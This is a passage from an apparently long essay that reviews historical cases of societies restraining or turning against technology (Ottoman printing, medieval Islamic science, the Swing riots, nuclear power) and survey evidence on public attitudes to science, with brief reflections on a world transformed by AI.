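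In Blair's account, the rumour of a ban on printing survived because Europeans could cite it as proof of Eastern inferiority, and because nineteenth-century Ottoman and Arab writers used the history of printing to argue that a modern society had to limit the influence of religion. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the reports of bans unfounded.

In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) share the doubts about the early decrees but still think the sultans severely restricted printing in Arabic script. They point out that Jewish immigrants printed in Istanbul from 1493 and Armenians from the 1560s, each in their own script, so the skills were available. They also quote the decree of 1727, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden", and they read this as announcing the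 end of a prohibition. Schwartz concluded that Müteferrika used the decree to promote his press by including it in his first book.

The three economists explain the supposed restriction by what printing would have done to the sultan's income. Religious scholars told people that the sultan had a right to rule, and people who believed this paid their taxes more willingly. The scholars' influence depended on teaching, which they did mostly by word of mouth. Cheap books would have let people learn without them. The sultan's revenue in the model is

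R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

Here S₀ is the surplus society produces above its needs without printing, β₀ sets the basic share the ruler can collect, and θ measures how productively people use the new technology, with θ = 1 meaning they do not use it. The number γ is negative if the technology damages the ruler's legitimacy. When γ is negative, a higher θ gives the ruler a smaller share of a larger surplus, and revenue is highest at θ = −1/γ.

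Suppose unrestricted printing would double the surplus, so that θ can rise to 2. If γ is −0.4, the ruler gains most by allowing it fully, which raises revenue by about 34 per cent. If γ is −0.7, unrestricted printing would slightly lower revenue, but allowing only some uses, up to θ = 1.43, would raise it by about 6 per cent. If γ is −1.2, unrestricted printing would cost the ruler 40 per cent of their revenue, so the ruler does best to ban printing completely. Society loses the same potential gain from a ban whether the ruler's motive is religion or revenue.

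The model also fits the Ottomans' adoption of guns. Firearms helped the sultan conquer territory and collect taxes, and by the mid-sixteenth century most of his elite infantry carried them. A ruler who disliked new things in general would have resisted guns as well. According to the same account, European kings had less to lose from printing because they already relied less on the Church for legitimacy. By the eighteenth century, corruption had damaged the standing of the leading Ottoman religious families, and provincial notables had become another source of support for the sultan, so he had less to lose by licensing a press. The mechanism differs from Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which a ruler fears being replaced, but both predict that rulers will block some inventions and welcome others.

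The ban that the theory is meant to explain may never have existed. Low demand could explain much of the delay. Historians put Ottoman literacy at 2 or 3 per cent as late as 1800, and professional scribes supplied the books that readers wanted. Müteferrika's press and its successors published only 33 books between 1727 and the end of the century. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the nineteenth century and treats Müteferrika's press as something of an accident.

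Even this slow start does not show whether rules or low demand limited printing, because the licence excluded religious books, for which demand was probably greatest. The government lifted that exclusion in 1802. In the decade after the government founded an official newspaper press in 1831, six new presses published 278 books. This growth fits the theory that rules had held printing back, but growing demand from new schools and government offices explains it about as well.

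Some Ottomans may also have printed in Arabic script earlier than historians used to think. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes Arabic-script tax receipts printed from blocks in the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or forgers may have made them. Either way, people were willing to print in Arabic script when they had a practical reason.

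### Scientific writing in the medieval Islamic world

Scholars have argued for much longer about whether the Islamic world lost interest in science in general than about its response to printing. Between about 800 and 1100, people working under Muslim rule made major advances in algebra, optics, astronomy and medicine. In *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, the Oxford economist Chaney (2023) counted authors to try to establish when this activity declined. He combined modern library catalogues with historical biographical dictionaries and obtained 42,748 names, including 31,888 people who died between 800 and 1500. He estimates that these 31,888 are about 40 per cent of all authors who worked in the Islamic world in those centuries.

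Chaney recorded which authors were scientists, which held government posts and which had ties to a madrasa, a college that mainly taught religious law.

| Authors who died in the | Scientists | Madrasa ties | Government posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800s | 3.5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| 900s | 4.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 1000s | 3.0% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| 1100s | 2.7% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 1200s | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 1300s | 2.0% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
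| 1400s | 1.4% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Chaney attributes the decline to a change in who controlled careers. Government secretaries had been important patrons of science, partly because they used mathematics in their work. From the eleventh century, conservative religious scholars gained power at their expense, in what historians call the Sunni Revival. The new madrasas offered salaries for religious learning, and their leaders discouraged reasoning that might undermine their authority, so an ambitious young man had less to gain from astronomy and more from law. The share of books that were commentaries on earlier works also rose, in a seventeenth-century catalogue, from under 10 per cent of those written before 1000 to over 30 per cent of those from the fifteenth century.

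Geography gives the argument some support. Madrasas spread from east to west, and scientific writing declined later in North Africa and Muslim Spain than in the east. Chaney finds that the eastern decline began more than a century before the Mongols invaded, so the invasion is unlikely to have started it. He also finds little sign that the population had become more devout. Biographers described fewer authors as unusually religious in the fifteenth century than in the ninth.

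The dates of the decline are less certain than the decline itself. The proportion of scientists was about the same in the 1200s as in the 1000s, and much of the fall came afterwards. In the biographical dictionaries alone, the fall becomes statistically clear only for authors who died in the 1200s, and in the library catalogues only for those who died in the 1300s. The numbers are also small. The percentages imply roughly 200 scientists among authors who died in the 900s and fewer than 50 among those who died in the 1400s, so a few dozen astronomers missing from the sources would noticeably change the proportions.

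*When did Islamic science die (and who cares)?* (Ragep, 2008) argued that Islamic science flourished for centuries after 1100. Astronomers at Maragha, in Iran, worked in a large observatory paid for by a Mongol ruler. Their successors at Samarkand revised Ptolemy's star catalogue in the fifteenth century, and Copernicus used planetary models very like those of Islamic astronomers. A physician discovered that blood passes from the heart through the lungs and back. Ragep estimated that researchers had studied less than 5 per cent of the surviving material, so the archives may contain the work of many more such astronomers.

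Chaney replies to this school of historians that Western neglect of later scientists cannot explain why dictionaries written in the Islamic world show the same decline. This answer is good but incomplete, because religious scholars wrote many of the dictionaries and may have been more interested in people like themselves. Examples of brilliant late work do not refute him, since a field can produce its best scientist while attracting fewer people. Traversing Tradition's *Sonja Brentjes on the Post-Classical Sciences* (2026) similarly argues that the presence of some scientists and scientific books in the later Muslim empires does not show that science was flourishing as it once had.

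Solomon (2022), in *Arabic Science in Decline?*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, also found that the share of scientific work fell in the eleventh and twelfth centuries. He used the same seventeenth-century catalogue, which lists about 15,000 books, and 17,262 titles from manuscript collections around the world. But he thinks religious scholars absorbed science into their own learning instead of opposing it. They needed astronomy to set prayer times, for instance, and they taught it. In his view, this opened new lines of research at first and limited them later.

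If Solomon is right, the decline involved little backlash. Even if Chaney is right, nobody decided that science should end. The clearest act of suppression came much later, in 1580, when Sultan Murad III ordered the demolition of an observatory in Istanbul that astronomers had been using for only about three years. The slow change in salaries and appointments probably contributed far more to the decline. Rulers began to reverse the decline mainly because of foreign armies. The Ottomans founded a naval engineering school in the 1770s after the Russians destroyed their fleet, and Egypt's ruler sent students to Paris in 1826 as part of his effort to build a modern state and army.

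### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Target | Did anyone choose the restraint? | Did anyone enforce it? | Did outside pressure end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese guns, about 1638–1853 | Fighting with guns, and unlicensed gunmaking | Yes, but nobody chose to halt gun design | Yes, with help from villages | Largely, though order was already weakening |
| Ming voyages, after 1433 | One expensive state programme | Yes, to save money and for court politics | Hardly necessary | No, the state never revived them |
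| Ming private sea trade, 1371–1567 | Unlicensed overseas trade and the ships for it | Yes, mainly for coastal security | Badly | No, smuggling and piracy did |
| Ottoman printing, to 1727 or later | Printing in Arabic script | Disputed | Disputed | Only indirectly |
| Islamic science, from about the 1000s | Science in general, in Chaney's account | No single decision | Mostly through salaries and appointments | Partly, through reforms after about 1770 |

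No ruler in the table tried to stop progress in general. Those who restrained a technology on purpose wanted security, savings or obedience, and they usually welcomed other inventions that served the same purpose. The cases therefore give little support to the idea that a society could decide it had enough technology overall and keep to that decision for centuries. The science figures are the only evidence here of a broad decline, and nobody planned it.

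The cases are harder to apply to a world with no outside rival, because all of these states had rivals. When a foreign fleet ends a policy after two centuries, we can't tell whether it would otherwise have lasted another fifty years or another thousand. The Japanese could also see from American steamships what they had missed, whereas a world government that had halted research everywhere would have no more advanced neighbour to compare itself with.

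Tokugawa Japan fought almost no wars for more than two centuries, which makes it the closest case to a small world without rivals. Its weapons stopped improving, but its forestry and surgery continued to advance. People in a peaceful world after the transition might likewise lose interest in military research without a ban, and still want better medicine. The Ming experience suggests that a country's own people would defeat a ban on something they want every day, unless the government could enforce it much better than the Ming coastguards did. AI could make such enforcement possible, so the failure of past bans is weaker evidence about future ones than it seems.

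Smugglers defied the Ming because they already knew the value of foreign trade. Most Ottoman subjects, however, could not read and had little reason to demand cheap printed books until schools and books had spread together. An invention like printing, which creates its own demand, can stay rare for centuries with very little enforcement. A society that stopped research would likewise have no experience of the inventions it was missing, and might feel no pressure to start again.

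## Whether backlash causes stagnation or stagnation causes backlash

Technological progress has sometimes slowed when many people were hostile to it, and either the slowdown or the hostility could have caused the other. If hostility comes mainly from stagnation, rapid growth after a singularity should prevent it. But if people turn against science because it disrupts their lives, rapid growth would make them more hostile.

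Four hypotheses cover the possibilities, and each implies something about timing.

| Hypothesis | What should come first | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fast change causes backlash | A new technology spreads quickly | The people it harms should be the most hostile |
| Backlash causes stagnation | Hostility grows while progress is still fast | The technologies people oppose should slow the most |
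| Stagnation causes backlash | Progress or incomes stop rising | Hostility should fade when growth returns |
| The two arise separately | Neither, as a rule | Technologies that nobody opposes should slow too |

More than one explanation can be true, since fast change could provoke a backlash that then stops the change. Many writers also use "stagnation" to mean that living standards have stopped rising, but technology can still advance when that happens, as Mill recognised.

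### Machine-breaking in England

Many Luddites, the most famous opponents of technology, did not object to new machines as such. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* traces the movement to Nottinghamshire stocking makers in 1811, whose trade had used knitting frames for about two hundred years. They were angry with employers who cut pay, hired workers without apprenticeships and used wide frames to make cheap, inferior goods. When a group attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell that November, they smashed the wide frames and left the ordinary ones alone. In Yorkshire, by contrast, skilled cloth finishers attacked frames that did their jobs.

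Griffin notes that the main waves of machine-breaking, in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, all came during financial crises or depressions. This timing suggests that stagnation causes backlash, at least if stagnation means falling incomes.

The wave of 1830 is a better test of whether machines also mattered. That year farm labourers in southern and eastern England set fires, demanded higher wages and destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Some of their threatening letters bore the name "Swing". Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five.

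Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and agricultural surveys to locate threshing machines, then compared the machines' locations with those of the riots across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

This comparison could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, or some third factor may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Machines were about half as common in parishes where all the soil was heavy as in parishes where none was. Clay parishes also had fewer riots between 1830 and 1832, probably because they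 had fewer machines, since soil had no clear relation to unrest before 1830. From these differences, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots over those years.

That figure is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is probably so high because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had an advertisement for one. If advertisements missed about eight in nine machines everywhere, each machine would have led to about 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

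Labourers rioted less over machines when they had somewhere else to work. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing centres, the association between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the other half.

The study compares places during a single outbreak, so it cannot explain the outbreak's timing. One West Sussex farm had installed a threshing machine nearly forty years before labourers in the county rose against the machines. The machines seem to explain much of where people rioted, and the slump seems to explain much of the timing. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per British worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Many labourers therefore faced fast technical change and nearly stagnant pay at the same time.

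The rioters did hold back the threshing machine. Griffin finds that in many districts it did not come back into general use until about 1840. In an earlier draft of their study, the two economists estimated that a parish at an average distance from the attacks had a third more inventors over the following decade than one where rioters had broken machines. That comparison did not use soil, so it is weaker evidence that the attacks caused the difference. But British industry as a whole kept mechanising, and its mills went from about 2,400 power looms in 1813 to about 100,000 twenty years later.

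### A ten-year holiday for science

In September 1927, the Bishop of Ripon preached in Leeds about the pace of research while the British Association for the Advancement of Science was meeting there. According to Time's *At Leeds*, he suggested that happiness outside scientific circles would not necessarily suffer if every physical and chemical laboratory closed for ten years and people put the same energy into learning to get along. The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) reports that he exempted physiological research and thought human nature was not yet fit to use safely the powers science kept providing. The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge replied that the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who had been afraid of trains that went forty miles an hour.

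The Depression gave the proposal a larger audience. In *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's*, Kevles finds that it received more attention from the press and the pulpit in the early 1930s than when the bishop made it. Many Americans had begun to ask whether machines destroyed more jobs than they created. American Federation of Labor president William Green explained that workers whom machines displaced in the 1920s had found jobs in new industries, but that no new industries were now hiring. English farm labourers far from a manufacturing town had been in much the same position.

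So the complaint about fast change came first, and the slump made it popular, though how popular is uncertain. Weiner points out in *Physics in the Great Depression* that people only occasionally expressed the "Stop Science" view in public. Leading scientists still considered it a serious threat because they were asking for more public money at the time.

Congress cut the budgets of the federal scientific agencies by an average of 12.5 per cent. The National Bureau of Standards, the largest government employer of physicists, effectively lost 70 per cent of its operating funds between 1932 and 1934. New PhDs struggled to find work, and the physics department at the University of Illinois had half its former operating funds and no money for new equipment. But legislators were short of money for everything, and private universities had lost much of their investment income, so the cuts would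 probably have happened even if nobody had disliked science.

Economic stagnation in the 1930s fed a revolt against science, but technology kept advancing. The economic historian Alexander Field estimates that total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital, grew by about 2.3 per cent a year in the United States between 1929 and 1941. That was faster than in the 1920s or the decades after the war. American manufacturers employed about 11,000 research scientists and engineers in 1933 and 28,000 in 1940.

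### Physics in Weimar Germany

Germans had more reason than Americans to doubt the benefits of progress, having lost the First World War and then much of their savings. In 1971, the historian Paul Forman argued that public hostility changed what German physicists believed. *The Forman Thesis* (Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler, 2011) summarises his argument. Fashionable books such as Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* turned educated people against rationality, materialism and progress. Critics especially disliked causality, the principle that earlier events strictly determine later ones. Several prominent physicists offered to abandon or restrict it before 1925, when quantum mechanics gave them a technical reason to do so. Forman concluded that they were adapting their views to their audience.

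The historians Kraft and Kroes objected in 1984 that physicists did not generally connect quantum theory with a failure of causality until 1927, so Forman had projected the connection into an earlier period. The philosopher Michael Stöltzner has traced similar doubts about causality to physicists in Vienna before the war, when the public mood was quite different. According to *An Empirico-Critical Examination of “Vienna Indeterminism”*, a CHSTM page about Forman's later research, historians never cite his thesis without signalling some reservation.

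Forman's account is more plausible because David Bohm and John Bell later persuaded many physicists that causal interpretations of quantum mechanics are possible. The theory's success alone therefore did not force the physicists of the 1920s to give up causality. They had some choice, and culture may have influenced it.

Even if Forman was right about the physicists' motives, German physics did not slow down. Physicists in Germany developed much of quantum mechanics in the environment he described. They could do so partly because the government and foreign donors kept funding research, regardless of what Spengler's readers thought of it. The Nazi government did far more harm to physics after 1933, when it dismissed about 15 per cent of the country's academic physicists, mostly because they were Jewish. It acted out of hatred for the people it dismissed rather than for physics, and it kept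 spending heavily on new weapons.

### The American slowdown after 1970

Those who think backlash causes stagnation are usually thinking of the United States after about 1970. The economist Robert Gordon estimates that total factor productivity there grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, and about 0.6 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014.

In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), the engineer J. Storrs Hall compared the predictions of mid-century science fiction with what happened. Predictions that required little energy, such as pocket computers, mostly came true, while those that required a lot mostly failed. Energy use per American had grown for generations before it levelled off in the 1970s. For this, Hall blames a new fear of powerful technology, along with regulation, lawsuits and government control of research funding.

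The investor Peter Thiel made a similar argument in *The End of the Future* (2011). He thinks computing advanced quickly while energy, transport and medicine disappointed, partly because governments regulate physical things much more than software. He dates the cultural defeat of progress to the summer of 1969, when the Woodstock festival took place a few weeks after the Moon landing. Stent saw the hippies as a symptom of slowing progress, but Thiel treats them as a cause. Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, says earlier generations had revolutions in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine at about the same time, whereas people since 1970 have had only one, in information. He lists loss of belief in progress, regulation and centralised research funding among the likely causes of the slowdown.

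The order of events fits this account fairly well. Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her attack on the careless use of pesticides, in 1962, and the government created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. Productivity growth slowed sharply a few years later. But oil prices also quadrupled in 1973–74, and productivity slowed at about the same time in Western Europe and Japan, which had different laws. The economist Wayne Gray estimated in 1987 that safety and environmental regulation accounted for about 30 per cent of the slowdown in American manufacturing in the 1970s, which leaves most of it to other causes. His estimate leaves out the benefits of cleaner air and safer factories, which productivity statistics do not count.

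Hall's main example, private aviation, shows how hard it can be to undo a decline. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed the cost of accident lawsuits, and in 1994 Congress protected them from most claims about older aircraft. Production then rose but never came close to its former level. Either lawsuits had caused only part of the decline, or the industry had lost customers and skills that legal protection could not restore.

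### Nuclear power

Nuclear power provides better evidence, because countries with access to the same technology treated it very differently. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, dates American opposition to the early 1960s, when local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California. Campaigners never won a national ban, but the federal safety regulator kept tightening its rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. American utilities have completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both in Georgia.

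To estimate how much this harms the country, Heninger supposed that nuclear power replaced coal or natural gas in generating a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, gas about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03.

| Fuel replaced | Direct saving a year | Climate damage avoided a year | Early deaths avoided a year |
|---|---|---|---|
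| Coal | $16 billion | $30 billion | about 20,000 |
| Natural gas | Little or none | $20 billion | about 2,000 |

The direct saving depends on Americans building reactors for roughly a quarter of the present American cost, which is about what South Koreans pay. The row for gas is probably closer to what a policy change would achieve today, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 per cent to 20 per cent between 2010 and 2022.

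Germany's government decided to close its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Closing half of them led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution and cost about $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage. The reductions in waste and accident risk were worth about $0.2 billion a year. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and in 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to bring it back. France's government announced its nuclear programme in the 1970s without a public or parliamentary debate, and the country gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors.

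These differences suggest that public hostility can hold back a useful technology for decades. The American case is less clear than the German or Italian one, though. After 1973, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and they had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Heninger is also unsure whether activists raised costs on purpose or the regulator had no reason to care if anyone built a plant. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. Regulators with those incentives could slow a technology even if the public did not much mind it.

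According to the same summary, blocking the use of a technology can also stop it from improving. Builders usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Suppose each doubling of the number of reactors cuts their cost by 20 per cent. After five doublings, a reactor would cost 33 per cent of the original price. If protesters stop construction after two, the price stays at 64 per cent, and opponents can argue that reactors are too expensive to build.

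AI Impacts found similar restraint in two other fields. Climate scientists and activists largely prevented research into cooling the planet by dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere, although this cooling might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Ethics committees rarely allow trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, although such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier. But in all three fields, most of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to any one company or official, so these cases are weaker evidence that people can resist a technology that would make its owner rich.

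Opposition to nuclear power has since weakened. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its plan to phase out reactors, and President Trump ordered American regulators to decide on new ones within 18 months. That August, the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new plants. In a Taiwanese referendum the same month, about three-quarters of voters wanted to reopen the island's last reactor, which had closed in May, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2026 the company that owned the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. Fear of depending on imported gas, concern about the climate and the electricity demand of AI data centres all contributed.

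Political decisions can change faster than industries can recover. Two nuclear reactors in Georgia went into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. In October 2025, crews in Bavaria blew up the cooling towers of a nuclear plant that had been running four years earlier.

### Whether ideas have become harder to find

A rival explanation for the slowdown needs no hostility at all. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), start from a simple identity:

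growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that the effective number of American researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, equivalent to halving every 13 years. Together, these changes imply that growth fell to about 56% of its earlier rate (23/41). To keep growth constant, the country would have had to double its research effort every 13 years.

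The pattern holds in fields that few people have opposed. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If regulation were the main reason for the national decline, research productivity should not have fallen in computing, which Thiel considers lightly regulated. The national decline should also have started around 1970, but the four economists measured it from the 1930s onwards.

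But measured research productivity can fall for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. If scientists invent a better reactor but nobody is allowed to build it, they look unproductive because their work adds nothing to growth. Scarcer ideas also cannot explain why reactors became nine times as expensive. When a field runs out of good ideas, its products should stop getting better or cheaper, but people should still be able to make the old ones for about the same price. Scarcer ideas may therefore explain much of the national slowdown, while hostility and regulation explain why some technologies did so much worse than others.

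### Slow growth and intolerance

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that stagnation makes societies less open. People judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most people see that they live better than they used to, they worry less about whether others are catching up. When their incomes stop rising, they care more about how they compare with others, and they are more likely to resent immigrants, minorities and anyone else who seems to be gaining on them. The effect depends on how fast incomes are rising, so even a rich society can become intolerant if it stops growing.

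Friedman supports this with long histories of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In the United States, typical family incomes roughly doubled between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, and in those years Congress banned racial discrimination and opened immigration to people from more countries. Southern states took the vote away from most of their black citizens in the 1890s, during and after a severe depression. After two decades of slow income growth, Californians voted in 1994 to deny most public services to illegal immigrants. Friedman admits that the Great Depression is a large exception, because Americans responded with the New Deal, which made their country more generous in many ways. Four countries also provide few booms and slumps, and a historian looking for a pattern can find explanations for the cases that do not fit.

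Friedman's subject is also tolerance of other people, which is different from tolerance of technology. The 1960s are one of his best examples of growth making Americans more open, yet campaigns against pesticides and nuclear power began to spread in that decade. Fast growth may have made people both more generous to each other and less willing to put up with polluted rivers. The revolt against science in the 1930s fits the hypothesis that stagnation causes backlash much better than the environmental movement does.

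### The language of progress before industrialisation

Just as hostility might slow progress, enthusiasm might help to start it. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress in the Run-up to the Industrial Revolution* (2023), Ali Almelhem, Murat Iyigun, Austin Kennedy and Jared Rubin looked for evidence of this in 173,031 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They used a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics, and classified each work by how much it had to do with science, religion and political economy. They then measured how often each work used the language of progress.

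The language of science began to separate from that of religion in the seventeenth century, and scientific writing became more oriented towards progress during the Enlightenment. Practical works on industry changed most, especially those that combined science with political economy. These works already used more of the language of progress in the seventeenth century. Steam-powered factories did not become common until well over a hundred years later, so the belief in progress cannot simply have been a response to industrial growth.

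This still does not show that the belief caused the growth. England's trade and cities were already expanding in the seventeenth century, and writers may have written about improvement because they could see it happening. Prosperity could also have created a market for optimistic books. Most English people neither wrote such books nor read them. That is less of a problem if Mokyr is right that a small group did most of the inventing, but then most people's opinions would not have mattered much either way.

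In 2024, Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch applied the same idea to recent books. He found that words related to progress and the future had become about a quarter less common since the 1960s, while words related to risk and worry had become several times more common. This change started before productivity slowed, as Hall and Thiel would expect. However, the mix of books in large digital collections also changes over time, and a society may discuss risks more because it has learned about them. In 1950, for example, people wrote little about the dangers of asbestos, mainly because they did not know about them.

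### Fast change and stagnant incomes after a transition

Fast technical change seems most dangerous when it takes away people's income and they can't earn one elsewhere, as happened to the English labourers who lived far from a manufacturing town. An AI that could do every job would put everyone in that position, so people's reaction would depend heavily on whether they had another source of income.

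Friedman's argument has different implications for such a world depending on who gains from the growth. If most people shared in it, their lives would improve faster than those of any earlier generation, which should make them less resentful. If the owners of the machines kept nearly all the gains, everyone else would experience very rapid change while their incomes stagnated, as many labourers did in 1830. National growth figures would be high in both cases. Growth would also have to end eventually, perhaps at technological maturity. People might then resent each other again, but there would be little further progress to oppose.

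The evidence that backlash causes stagnation is good for particular technologies but weak for whole economies. Opponents of nuclear power succeeded because reactors are large, expensive and slow to build, governments had to approve each one, and coal and gas were available instead. Data centres resemble reactors in most of these respects, and if AI did nearly all research, people who blocked data centres could slow many fields at once. But AI systems might need less real-world practice than reactor builders do, in which case a ban on using an invention would do less to stop them from improving it.

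Technology could also stagnate without any hostility towards it, either because the population falls, as Hanson expects, or because ideas run out. In the model Bloom and his colleagues use, ideas become harder to find as people discover more of them, regardless of how long the discoveries take. If machines achieved a century of progress in a decade, research productivity would halve about every 16 months instead of every 13 years, and research effort would have to double just as often to maintain that pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for AI in 2025 implies much faster growth than that. But research effort cannot keep doubling forever, so progress would eventually slow even if everyone still wanted it.

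## Whether richer and safer people care less about progress

Stent doubted that people would keep wanting progress, because he thought secure parents raise less driven children. If he was right, people in rich countries should already care less about science than people in poor ones, and interest in science should fall as a country grows richer. People who no longer need to strive, because of luck or success, should also gradually give up what they used to strive for.

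### The post-industrial hypothesis

The 1989 Eurobarometer, a regular survey of the European Community, measured people's knowledge and opinions of science. John Durant, Martin Bauer and colleagues used such data to argue that public attitudes to science change as a country develops. While a country is industrialising, people see science as a way out of poverty, and those who know most about it admire it most. In a post-industrial country, where services have replaced factories as the main employer, people know more about science but idealise it less. They take its benefits for granted and begin to ask whether research is ethical and who gains from it.

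*Two cultures of public understanding of science and technology in Europe* (Bauer, Gaskell and colleagues, 2000) gave the idea its usual name. *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007) classed Denmark and Germany as post-industrial, France and Britain as industrialised, and Portugal and Ireland as still industrialising. Knowledge of science, interest in it and approval of it were only weakly correlated in the post-industrial countries and more strongly correlated in the other four.

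Knowledge and approval of science can be weakly correlated even where enthusiasm for science has not fallen. Suppose that in one country well-informed people rate science at 8 out of 10 and everyone else rates it at 5, while in another both groups rate it at 8. Knowledge has no connection with approval in the second country, but average approval is higher there. Stent's argument depends on average enthusiasm falling, which needs separate evidence.

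Some evidence supports the hypothesis that people in richer countries care less about progress. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Views of Science and Technology*, surveys in the 1990s found that interest in science was greatest in European countries at low to middle levels of development and lower in the richest. In the 2000s, people in India and China were very optimistic about science, while those in rich European countries were more ambivalent. But *Highly esteemed science* (2019), a study of letters to Dutch newspapers, notes that most surveys find very positive attitudes to science in modern Western societies, especially when people compare it with parliament or the press. Danes, whom the hypothesis treats as typical of a post-industrial public, are also unusually resistant to conspiracy theories about science. *Citizens and conspiratorial anti-science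 beliefs* (2024) examines belief in two such theories across 38 European countries. In Denmark, 75 per cent of people rejected both and 2 per cent accepted both, while in Montenegro, a much poorer country, 16 per cent rejected both and 59 per cent accepted both.

### Later surveys

A 2011 survey for Spain's BBVA Foundation covered the United States and ten European countries. Its questions included whether science is the motor of progress and whether people would be better off living more simply with less science. The researchers found no marked differences between countries, though people tended to have fewer reservations about science in the countries with the most intense scientific activity, including Germany and Denmark.

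Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, used a much larger survey, of 149,014 people in 144 countries in 2018. In every country except Morocco, people who knew more about science were more positive about it. This suggests that the connection does not disappear as countries get richer, though they did not test whether it weakens. People in richer countries were slightly more positive on average. A country one standard deviation above the mean in income per person scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. People in the richest fifth of their country were also a little more positive than those in the poorest fifth.

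These questions mainly asked whether science benefits people, including people like the respondent. Someone who lives far from a clinic may admire science and still answer no, so rich countries could score higher simply because their citizens benefit more from science.

The World Values Survey offers some evidence that wealth may reduce optimism about science and technology. *The Public Face of Science Across the World* (Nisbet and Nisbet, 2019) analysed answers from about 81,000 people in 54 countries, collected between 2010 and 2014. It measured optimism with three questions: whether science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable; whether they will bring more opportunities for the next generation; and whether they have made the world better off. After allowing for other differences, people were less optimistic in countries with higher human development, a measure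 that combines income, health and education (standardised coefficient −0.16). But they were more optimistic in countries that produced more patents and scientific papers (0.17).

These two coefficients are hard to interpret separately, because countries that are high on one measure are nearly always high on the other. Development alone explained 71 per cent of the variation in scientific output, which implies a correlation of about 0.84. A country that is one standard deviation more developed would therefore typically be 0.84 standard deviations more productive in science, and the combined difference in optimism would be

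−0.16 + 0.84 × 0.17 ≈ −0.02

This is almost nothing. But Nisbet and Nisbet also found less optimism in countries with more political freedom. The sum leaves this out, so typical rich democracies may still be somewhat less optimistic. Still, average optimism was at least 6 out of 10 in every country, and it was 7.2 in the United States.

Within countries, people who had rarely gone without food, medicine or cash were more optimistic about science than those who had often gone without them, which is the opposite of what Stent's theory predicts. The association is small, with a coefficient of 0.09, but it comes from the question closest to what Stent meant by security.

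The choice of statistic can also change the impression a survey gives. ITIF's *Americans Are Less Optimistic About Science and Technology* (2018) counts only people who completely agreed that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. This share did not consistently fall with wealth. It was lower among Americans (12.6 per cent) and Germans (20 per cent) than among Chinese (23 per cent), but higher among Swedes (25 per cent) and Australians (26 per cent).

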